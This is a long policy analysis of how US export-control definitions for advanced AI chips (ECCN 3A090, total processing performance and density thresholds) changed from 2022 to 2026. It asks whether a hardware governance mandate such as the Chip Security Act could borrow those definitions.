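# Using export-control chip definitions to decide which AI chips a hardware governance mandate covers

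## Export-control chip definitions and what a hardware mandate would ask of them

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may receive them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on items with both civilian and military uses. Its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022, the EAR have included categories for the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models. These categories are based mainly on a chip's speed and the area of silicon that delivers it.

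A hardware mandate would legally require AI chips to have a governance feature, such as a means of verifying where a chip is or reporting how its owner uses it. Whoever drafts the mandate has to state which chips it covers, and could use the existing export-control definition, which manufacturers know and BIS staff already answer questions about. But BIS wrote that definition to decide which chips may not go to certain countries. Whether it can also be used to decide which chips must carry a feature, at home as well as abroad, depends on how the definition works and on the limits of the law behind it.

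### How the control list works

Every entry on the Commerce Control List, which lists the items that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls by name, has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS's *Classify your item* explains that the first digit identifies the broad category, the letter identifies the product group, and the last three digits identify the particular entry. So 3A090 is a hardware entry in the electronics category and covers advanced AI chips. Its counterpart in the computer category, 4A090, covers the machines that contain them.

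An entry has two separate parts, a description of an item and a table of the destinations to which nobody may send it without a licence. In the version of 3A090 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule of February 2025, each paragraph has its own licence requirement. Paragraph a describes the most powerful chips and requires a licence for every destination, though the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this worldwide requirement. Paragraph b describes less powerful chips, which need a licence only for certain groups of countries, including China. Paragraph c covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, and requires a licence for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo. A mandate that referred simply to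 "3A090" would therefore require governance features on memory stacks as well as on processors.

The February 2025 rule was issued only to correct one row of the table. A month earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had written that the requirement applied to "the entire entry, except 3A090.a", and the correction made the row apply to 3A090.a. No chip entered or left the category. Another January 2025 rule, as BIS described it, expanded controls on chips that 3A090.a already covered. Both rules would have changed the scope of a duty tied to whether a chip needs a licence, but not the scope of one tied to the category.

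The seller normally classifies a chip, and does so when it plans to export it. The seller can ask the manufacturer for the chip's export control classification number (ECCN), work it out from the specifications, or apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an official classification. According to BIS's guide for exporters, only then can the seller look up which countries require a licence. This procedure does not require a firm to classify a chip that it does not plan to export. *What is an ECCN?*, published by BIS, tells exporters that a manufacturer that has exported an item before is likely to have its number, so one that has not may have no number on file. BIS publishes a table of companies' classification information, but companies contribute to it voluntarily, so a domestic regulator could not start from a complete register.

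The gap is probably narrow among designers of leading chips. A US company that sends design files to a factory in Taiwan is ordinarily exporting technology, so it has already had to think about the classification. The gap is wider for a firm that buys components and builds servers only for American customers, and it would widen further if American factories made more chips for American cloud companies.

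BIS sometimes requires more than the seller's word. Under a note to 3A090.a, a chip factory or packaging company that wants to export an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. It can rebut the presumption with a datasheet from a designer whom BIS has approved or authorised or, under set conditions on who packages the chip and where, by attesting that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, has 80 billion, according to NVIDIA (2022). A regulator could use the same presumption to enforce a mandate at the factory, although the existing one applies only when the factory exports the chip, re-exports it or transfers it abroad.

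### Total processing performance and performance density

The description in 3A090 turns on two quantities. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural networks repeat this step more than any other. Datasheets count it as two operations, which is why the formula contains a 2, so in practice one can multiply the datasheet's figure by the bit length. The bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication. Including it makes different number formats comparable, because a chip can often double its rate by halving the length of its numbers, which leaves the product unchanged.

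The second quantity relates speed to silicon:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which all leading AI chips use. It excludes memory dies.

For the H100 in its SXM form, the version for large servers, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That number assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero in a fixed pattern, and NVIDIA's 2022 description of the architecture shows that the shortcut doubles the rate. BIS counts dense calculations only, without the shortcut, so the figure for TPP is half as large, about 989 trillion. The result differs by number format:

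| H100 SXM, number format | Dense operations per second (trillions) | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, tensor cores | 67 | 64 | about 4,290 |
| 32-bit | 67 | 32 | about 2,140 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 989 | 16 | about 15,830 |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 1,979 | 8 | about 15,830 |

The highest value counts, so the H100 has a TPP of about 15,830. Its die measures 814 mm², which gives a performance density of about 19.4.

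Under the February 2025 text, a chip falls in paragraph a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The H100 exceeds both 4,800 and 5.92 by a factor of more than three. Its predecessor, the A100, performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, giving it a TPP of 4,992, only 4 per cent above the 4,800 threshold. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could install in larger numbers. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,800 on a 300 mm² die has a density of 6 and falls in paragraph a, while one with the same TPP on a 600 mm² die has a density of 3 and falls outside both paragraph a and paragraph b.

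Parts of the description depend on how the seller presents the product. Paragraphs a and b do not cover a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if it is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". The formula calls for the theoretical maximum rate, which BIS assumes is the highest rate the manufacturer claims in its literature. This assumption works well for commercial products, whose makers have strong reason to advertise speed, but less well for an accelerator that a cloud company designs for its own datacenters and never advertises.

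In its October 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries on the list. These paragraphs cover products that meet the same performance tests but belong under another heading, such as encryption equipment. A mandate that named only 3A090 and 4A090 would miss these products.

### What a worldwide mandate would have to settle

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in a chip, its firmware or the server that houses it that lets someone verify or limit how the chip is used. Location verification is one example. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't show that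 the chip is farther away, because network congestion may have caused the delay.

Another example is a time-limited operating licence. The chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid cryptographic key, and the manufacturer or a regulator issues a new key at intervals. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, a software key that renews a user's right to operate hardware already has the same classification as the hardware. If BIS later requires an export licence for the chip, the next key sent abroad needs one too. The rule does not cover keys that unlock dormant functions.

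Neither mechanism determines the scope of a duty to install it. A performance threshold identifies which chips are covered, but the drafter must still decide whether the duty applies to the bare chip or to the server. Deciding whose chips are covered is harder. Only the designer can add a circuit, the vendor can often add firmware, and a reporting system fails unless the operator keeps it connected, so the duty may have to fall on several companies in several countries. The drafter must also decide whether chips in the home country, allied countries and rival countries carry the same feature, and what happens when a chip moves between them.

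A mandate would also need a start date, and could cover chips designed, manufactured or sold after that day. Chips already in data centres might receive new firmware but cannot receive new circuitry. Export control largely avoids these timing problems because the parties check the rules in force when each chip is shipped. A mandate would apply to a chip throughout its working life, during which the definition may change.

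### Where export-control law stops

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the EAR. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, the president controls the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of items subject to US jurisdiction, and certain activities of US persons connected with weapons and foreign security services. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. *Part 734* defines a re-export of goods as a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country.

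A chip that a Californian company sells to a data centre in Virginia fits none of these definitions. A chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to the United States also falls outside their wording, because it does not go to a second foreign country. A seller who knows the buyer is about to smuggle the chips abroad can still violate the EAR, but that liability depends on the illegal export.

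Every item in the United States is "subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations), including the chip in Virginia. This gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) jurisdiction if someone exports the chip, but BIS cautions that it does not mean "that a license or other requirement automatically applies".

The Act also authorises "any other action necessary" to carry it out, but this seems a weak basis for a general duty on domestic products. One could argue that smugglers buy chips on the American market, so only a feature in every chip would make the export rules work. However, the clause serves a statute about exports, and a company that sells only to American customers would have good grounds to challenge a BIS rule on how it builds its chips. A domestic mandate needs other authority, and the most secure would be an act of Congress written for the purpose. That act would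 also have to give the ECCN its legal effect, since a BIS determination under the EAR does not decide whether any other regulatory programme applies.

Abroad, the reach is much longer. A foreign-made chip becomes subject to the EAR when it enters the United States, even in transit. It can also do so because of its contents: the usual limit is 25 per cent of its value in controlled American components, or 10 per cent for destinations under the strictest embargoes. The most powerful route is the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign goods because of the technology behind them. For AI chips the rule has three conditions:

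- The chip is in 3A090 or one of the related entries.
- It is the direct product of listed technology or software subject to the EAR, or it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself the direct product of such American technology or software.
- Someone involved knows that it is destined for a location within the rule's scope, which the text in force in August 2026 gives as anywhere in the world.

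A chip that a French company designs and a Taiwanese factory makes can fall under American law even if it contains no American parts, as long as the factory depends on American machines. Falling under American law does not by itself mean the chip needs a licence, and the non-enforcement announcement for the worldwide licence also applies to the rule's worldwide scope. The rule does not cover a chip designed and made without American tools, software, technology or components, so a worldwide mandate would have to cover that chip through another government's law or a treaty.

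### Three ways to borrow a definition

A legislature can adopt the export-control definition through a live reference, such as "any integrated circuit in ECCN 3A090.a, as amended", so that the definition in its law changes whenever BIS changes the entry. Exporters then have only one test to apply, and the legislature doesn't have to update the law as chips improve. A live reference in another country's statute would also allow BIS, a US agency, to change that country's law.

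A frozen copy uses the entry as it stood on a stated date, for instance 11 February 2025. Companies can plan around it, and later export decisions don't affect it. But as ordinary chips become faster, more of them will meet a threshold meant for exceptional ones, until the legislature updates it.

The third method is to copy the numbers, for example "a TPP of 4,800 or more", without mentioning the ECCN. This makes the new law independent of the list, but the law loses the technical notes unless the drafter copies them too. Without the rule that only dense calculations count, a chip with a TPP of 2,500 could be rated at 5,000 using its advertised sparse speed, and so be covered. The law would also lose the exemption for weaker chips that aren't marketed for data centres. The Chip Security Act, a congressional proposal for location verification, also draws its scope from export-control numbers.

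Two objections apply to borrowing these definitions, though not with equal force. The first is that BIS built the categories to deny capability. It presented the October 2023 revisions as "further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies" for military modernisation, and the U.S. Code ties the controls to purposes such as stopping weapons proliferation and limiting foreign military programmes that could threaten the United States or its allies. BIS also tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade, so the thresholds are a compromise between what China should not have and what American companies should be free to sell. There is no reason to expect the same thresholds to identify the chips that need a governance feature in the United States. The objection is weaker against the unit of measurement. TPP measures arithmetic that is useful for AI whoever owns the chip,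 so a mandate could keep the formula and choose its own threshold.

The other objection is that the definition changes with export politics, and at short notice. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and hear comments before making it. The February 2025 correction took effect on 11 February, appeared in the official journal on 14 February and was open for comment until 14 March. A live reference would let a similar change to the chip description alter companies' domestic duties before they had any formal chance to object. Using a frozen copy of the definition, or copying its numbers into the mandate, would avoid this.

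The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has defended introducing rules quickly on grounds that make sense when the goal is to deny buyers access to chips. After the first chip controls of October 2022, a commenter asked for longer notice, and BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. BIS also received a complaint that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rules, and that other firms would either not know whether they were complying or stop lawful sales out of caution. BIS disagreed about the complexity but simplified the text of 3A090, and it gave most of the 2023 changes a 30-day delay.

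Thirty days may be enough for an exporter to hold a shipment and consult a lawyer, but it is far too short for a manufacturer to add a circuit to a chip already in production. A firmware change is quicker, but only if the chip already has the secure hardware that the firmware needs.

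## How the US definition of a controlled AI chip has changed since 2022

BIS issued the first export-control definition of an AI chip in October 2022. By November 2026 it had taken at least a dozen further actions on advanced chips, but not all of them changed the definition. A new rule can change the performance test, add a new kind of product to the category, or specify how companies should treat a chip that nobody has classified. A rule that changes only the licence requirement would not affect a mandate that cites 3A090.

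### October 2022: processing speed and link speed

BIS's first advanced-chip rule, released on 7 October 2022, created 3A090 and 4A090. A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be at least 4,800. BIS now calls essentially this measure TPP. The chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions but excluding traffic to memory.

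Link speed matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once. Each chip works on part of the calculation and then shares its results with the others, so fast chips on slow links sit idle much of the time.

A chip was controlled only if it met both thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid the controls by keeping a product below either one. Nvidia did this with the A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market that kept the A100's arithmetic speed but cut the link speed from 600 to 400 GB/s. It made a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

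In January 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the same controls to Macau. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* explains that Macau is a Special Administrative Region of China and that buyers there might pass goods on to the mainland. The change added a destination but did not alter which chips 3A090 covered.

### October 2023: a new test for chips already on sale

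A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced paragraph a of 3A090, including its four subparagraphs, with new paragraphs a and b that use TPP and performance density. Link speed no longer counted. Paragraph a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The February 2025 text repeats these thresholds. Paragraph b covers data-centre chips below that level if they have a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

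The table applies the 2022 and 2023 tests to four Nvidia data-centre chips. Link speed means the speed of NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between chips. The H20 figures are the commonly reported ones. Nvidia announced the H200 after BIS released the 2023 test, so the chip's result under the 2022 test is hypothetical.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 test | Density | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
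| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | In | about 6.0 | In (paragraph a) |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Out: link too slow | about 6.0 | In (paragraph a) |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Out: processing too slow | about 2.9 | Out |
| H200 | about 15,830 | 900 | In | about 19.4 | In (paragraph a) |

3A090 began to cover Nvidia's A800 on 17 November 2023, when the revised rule took effect, although Nvidia had not changed the chip. The A800's TPP had always been above 4,800, and only its link speed had kept it outside 3A090. Under the revised rule, BIS stopped counting link speed.

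A hardware mandate with a live reference to 3A090 would have extended to the A800 on the same day, giving Nvidia only 30 days' notice to equip a product already on sale. A frozen copy of the 2022 text would have spared Nvidia the short notice but left the A800 permanently exempt. That would have been a poor result for a governance law, since an operator can train the same models on A800s as on A100s, though less efficiently.

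Nvidia designed the H20 after BIS had published the 2023 thresholds. Its TPP is about 30 points too low for one branch of paragraph b, and its density of 2.9 is just under the 3.2 that the other branch requires. It has fast memory and a fast link to other chips, neither of which the 2023 test measures. Fast memory is valuable for running a trained model, because the chip often spends longer fetching data than calculating. A mandate that borrowed the 2023 test would exempt the H20. A mandate alone might never have led a company to design a chip like it, because companies have less reason to design around a duty to add a feature than around a ban on sales to a large market.

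In the same rule, BIS replaced a 2022 catch-all clause that had extended the controls to any other item on the list that met the performance parameters of 3A090 or 4A090. The new ".z" paragraphs showed exporters which entries to check. BIS also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which it uses for national-security concerns, missile proliferation and US arms embargoes respectively, except for countries also in the allied groups A:5 or A:6. BIS would presume approval for most of the new destinations, but denial for Macau and the embargoed countries, including China.

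The rewriting of paragraph a also shows why it is risky for a statute to cite individual paragraphs of the category. After November 2023, a statute citing the 2022 paragraph 3A090.a.3 would have referred to a paragraph that no longer existed, and one citing 3A090.a would have referred to a different test than before. In spring 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to revise and clarify the 2023 text without changing the performance thresholds.

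### December 2024: memory enters 3A090

In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the category as 3A090.c, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The test for memory does not use TPP, since memory performs no calculations of the relevant kind:

Memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the package or stack in square millimetres

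Paragraph c covers high-bandwidth memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per mm². A stack of HBM3, a recent generation, transfers about 819 GB/s and occupies roughly 120 mm², so its density is nearly 7 GB/s per mm².

Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new control list entries in this rule and revisions to eight others, covering memory, chipmaking equipment, and related software and technology. Most of these changes would not have affected a mandate on AI chips, but the new paragraph c would have if the mandate cited "3A090" without naming a paragraph. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* gives the effective date as 2 December, three days before publication in the Federal Register, with compliance for certain items delayed until 31 December.

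If the mandate had required location verification, the leading manufacturers of this memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, would immediately have acquired a legal duty without having been consulted about the product. None of them sells the AI processors that the legislature had in mind. A memory stack only stores data and returns it on request. It has no network connection and no secure hardware for a key, and adding them would make little sense when the processor beside it can verify location.

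The duty would also have applied at an odd point in the supply chain. Memory makers ship their stacks to a packaging plant, which mounts them next to a processor, and exporters then classify the finished accelerator by its processing performance. The mandate would have required one feature in the loose stack and another in the accelerator that contains it.

BIS has faced the same problem in its own drafting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the agency's November 2026 rule covers 3A090 "except 3A090.c", the paragraph on memory. A mandate could contain the same exception or cite only paragraphs a and b, but a drafter working before December 2024 would have had no reason to do either, because paragraph c did not yet exist. That drafter could have kept memory out only by copying the definition as it then stood or by explicitly limiting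 the reference to processors.

### January 2025 to May 2026: same chips, different permissions

Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a series of new rules from the last weeks of the Biden administration and the first weeks of the second Trump administration. The most ambitious was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It kept the performance test but changed who needed a licence. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for chips in 3A090.a, computers in 4A090.a and the corresponding ".z" items. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and most companies had until 15 May to comply.

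Along with the requirement, the rule sorted countries into tiers, set allocations of computing power for some of them, and created new exceptions for close partners and small orders. It also created a separate category, 4E091, which would have been irrelevant to a mandate on chips because it covered the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of advanced closed models.

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that BIS announced no change to the older controls and did not say what would replace the rule. The rule's text stayed in the EAR for another eighteen months. That text would still have determined which chips fell under a mandate covering "any chip that requires a licence for every destination", because announcing that a regulation will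 not be enforced does not amend it. American data centres could have had to comply with the mandate while BIS was not enforcing the corresponding export requirement.

Exporters were also unsure whether an older requirement still applied under the non-enforcement policy. Since 17 November 2023, they had needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, even if the company's data centre was elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different section of the EAR, and BIS received questions about whether it had survived the policy, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A year after announcing the policy, BIS issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May 2026, which confirmed that the requirement still applied.

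In another January 2025 rule, on due diligence by chip factories, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a. The rule kept the thresholds but shifted the burden of proof, so a factory would have to handle a small designer's chip as 3A090.a if nobody could supply acceptable evidence to the contrary, even if its TPP was far below 1,600. Because BIS put the presumption in a note to the entry, a mandate with a live reference to 3A090.a would arguably include it too. BIS corrected the table of licence requirements a few weeks later, in February 2025.

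In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 without amending the list. Nvidia told investors that officials had said it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The government imposes such requirements through an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a particular company that it needs a licence for specified items. Link speed, which BIS had dropped from the category in 2023, was again a reason to restrict a chip, but only for companies that received a letter.

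The H20 stayed outside 3A090, so a mandate that cited the category would have exempted it. A mandate covering "chips that need a licence for China" would have included it because of correspondence between BIS and one manufacturer. Competitors and data-centre operators would have had trouble finding out whether their own products were in scope.

The H200, by contrast, belongs to 3A090.a, and until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse any application to send one to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The 2026 chip tariff uses the same two measures. BIS names AMD's MI325X as another chip that qualifies, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)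 puts its TPP at 20,919, which is 81 below the limit. BIS seems to have set the limits to include chips it already had in mind.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, and only to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. The applicant must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American customers. The recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

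Independent testing is the condition most relevant to a mandate. Before export, a US-headquartered laboratory with no financial interest in the transaction must confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. It may test a sample it selects from each batch. A domestic regulator could use the same laboratories to test accelerators that cloud companies build for themselves, because those companies publish no performance claims for them.

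### The rule of 19 November 2026

By 2026 a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent time on them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the Export Administration Regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts these rentals by controlling chip exports to the data centres that offer them. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

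Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. The National Law Review uses a TPP of 15,832 for the H100, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. A data centre using the newer B300, which has a TPP of about 54,000, exceeds the threshold at 223 chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. Sites that pool their computing power count together, even if their only link is digital, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its chips between buildings.

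BIS kept its unit of measurement here but set a new threshold for a new purpose, and a mandate could do the same. An aggregate threshold would suit a duty on operators, such as usage reporting, better than a duty on manufacturers, because manufacturers cannot know at the time of sale how many other chips the buyer will install with the one they are selling.

The rule also applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre abroad starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer that requires a licence. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence. An exception covers computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

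It is uncertain whether BIS may restrict remote access to advanced AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this authority, but Congress has not passed it. The case for BIS's authority is weaker still for a data centre in Virginia than for one in Malaysia. The National Law Review concludes that the text does not cover computing power rented from a US facility.

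BIS's summary of the rule lists a new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also counts a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. BIS can designate more countries.

Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the supplier reports to BIS each month. According to the National Law Review (2026), each report must list the parties, destination, ECCN paragraph, product name, TPP, quantity and date. BIS already uses the category to decide which chips companies must report, though only for shipments abroad.

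The rule removes two of the ways a chip factory can overcome the 3A090.a presumption if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of the five added countries. The factory can then no longer rely on an attestation about the finished chip, and in general the designer must have BIS approval or qualify as authorised. Factories and packaging companies also need a licence to transfer certain 3A090.a chips to any destination if the designer has neither status. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers of advanced chips in Israel, because a company headquartered there cannot qualify as authorised and must obtain approval. The law treats these chips differently because of where their designer is, even though the chips have not become faster or denser. The designer's location would be a strange reason to require location verification in one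 chip but not in an equivalent one.

The rule removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the EAR, including the worldwide licence requirement, the country tiers and the category for model weights. It keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so the EAR can still apply to chips made abroad. None of these provisions changes the performance thresholds in 3A090.

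In the preamble, BIS also states that the 2023 requirement about supplying chips "for an entity" headquartered in an embargoed country had always applied when such an entity had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that violated the requirement to disclose this voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. An agency can thus read an old provision more broadly than a company did, and a live reference does not protect the company against this. This dispute concerned who receives the computing power and did not affect the description of the chip.

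The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale sees this as evidence of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it. BIS's expertise is one of the main reasons to borrow export-control definitions, but a legislature that adopts a live reference accepts future amendments from whichever part of the executive controls export policy at the time, and that may not be BIS.

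### Rules that take effect before the comments arrive

A US agency normally publishes a proposed rule, collects comments and responds to them before issuing a final rule. BIS made most of the changes described here through interim final rules, which become law first and are open to comment afterwards. The November 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published, and comments are due by 19 January 2027. The January 2026 rule on the H200 was a final rule, but it allowed less participation, because BIS issued it with immediate effect and did not ask for comments.

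Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, exempts export-control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for notice, public participation and delayed effective dates. It also exempts them from that Act's chapter on judicial review, which companies usually rely on when they ask a court to set aside a regulation as arbitrary or poorly reasoned. A company can still argue that BIS has violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory authority, and the doubts about remote access concern that authority. But it is unlikely to persuade a court to reject the 4,800 threshold merely as a poor choice.

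A live reference could carry this immunity into domestic law. If a domestic agency adopted 3A090 through an ordinary regulation, a court could at least ask whether the agency had good reasons. But if Congress wrote the reference into the mandate, each later change by BIS would alter the duty without any new domestic decision for a court to review.

Comments have some influence on the definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 comments on its October 2022 rule, covering 78 topics, and worked extensively with its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, before it revised 3A090. But companies had been subject to the original text for a year by then.

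In an earlier reform, BIS moved items from the State Department's arms-control rules to its own, and the two departments generally published proposals first. BIS has explained that delay carried little risk because the items were already controlled. A domestic hardware mandate is more like that reform than like an emergency ban. Six months of consultation would not give an American data centre anything comparable to a foreign stockpile, although some buyers might rush to acquire chips without the required feature. The mandate could therefore require a domestic agency to publish a proposal before each change to the definition, even if BIS continues to amend its own list without notice.

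### How often the category itself changed

The table groups the main measures after October 2022 by what they changed. It leaves out some smaller licensing programmes, which would add only to the number of licence changes.

| Date | Measure | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Controls extended to Macau | Licence requirement |
| October 2023 | TPP and density replace link speed | Performance test and contents; also licence requirement |
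| Spring 2024 | Revisions and clarifications | Wording; thresholds unchanged |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory added | Contents |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Licence requirement |
| January 2025 | Foundry due diligence | Presumption |
| February 2025 | Correction to the licence table | Licence requirement |
| April 2025 | H20 letters | Licence requirement for particular companies |
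| May 2025 | Non-enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule | Enforcement of the licence requirement |
| January 2026 | H200-class chips | Review of licence applications |
| May 2026 | Guidance on company headquarters | Clarification of the licence requirement |
| November 2026 | Remote access | Licence requirement and presumption |

Of the twelve measures, two changed which products the category describes, and only one of those, in October 2023, changed which processors it covers. Two others changed the presumption about unclassified chips, seven concerned only the licence requirement or how BIS applied it, and one clarified the text. The criticism that the controls are unstable is therefore well founded for the licence requirement, which would be a poor basis for any domestic duty. It is much weaker for the performance test in 3A090.a, whose thresholds BIS has not changed for three years.

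Counting the measures gives each the same weight, which makes the category look somewhat more stable than it is. The October 2023 rule extended controls to the A800 and the H800, two of Nvidia's main products for China, only a year after BIS had created the test. Adding memory to the category would have made part of a mandate based on it unworkable. Chips take years to design, so even one such change per product generation would be a serious problem for a manufacturer that has to build in new circuitry. The Export Control Reform Act also doesn't require BIS to leave the thresholds unchanged for another three years.

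Stable thresholds have a drawback too, because they cover more chips as chips get faster. The A100 only just exceeded the 4,800 threshold, while the B300 scores more than eleven times that threshold. A copy of the definition frozen in November 2023 would have had the same problem to the same degree. Apart from the presumption, it would have covered the same processors ever since as a live reference to 3A090.a.

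## The Chip Security Act: a hardware requirement scoped by export-control numbers

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that would require companies to equip advanced AI chips sent abroad with some means of detecting smuggling, such as location verification. The bill defines these chips by listing export-control classification numbers, beginning with 3A090, rather than describing them in its own words. Drafters have rewritten this definition several times since 2025, each time to address a weakness in a bare list of numbers.

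The Chip Security Act is close to the easiest case for borrowing export-control definitions, because BIS would administer the requirement, exporters already classify the products, and the bill aims to keep chips from the same countries as the export controls do. Any difficulty here would probably be greater in a mandate for chips used in the United States.

### From a Senate bill to the 2027 defence package

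Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), with seven co-sponsors from both parties.

In the Senate bill's opening, its sponsors say they want American technology to be the foundation of AI worldwide and want to protect exported chips from diversion and theft. They also expect that better detection of smuggling would let the government relax export controls for friendly countries. Asianet Newsable reports that the House select committee on China linked the bill to its investigation of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that the committee says used advanced chips. All these reasons concern chips that leave the United States. They support a feature in a chip in Virginia only to the extent that smugglers might buy it.

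House drafters revised the bill in July 2025, and in August Huizenga prepared a version for that year's defence bill. Neither became law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 28 June, would add the measure to the 2027 defence bill.

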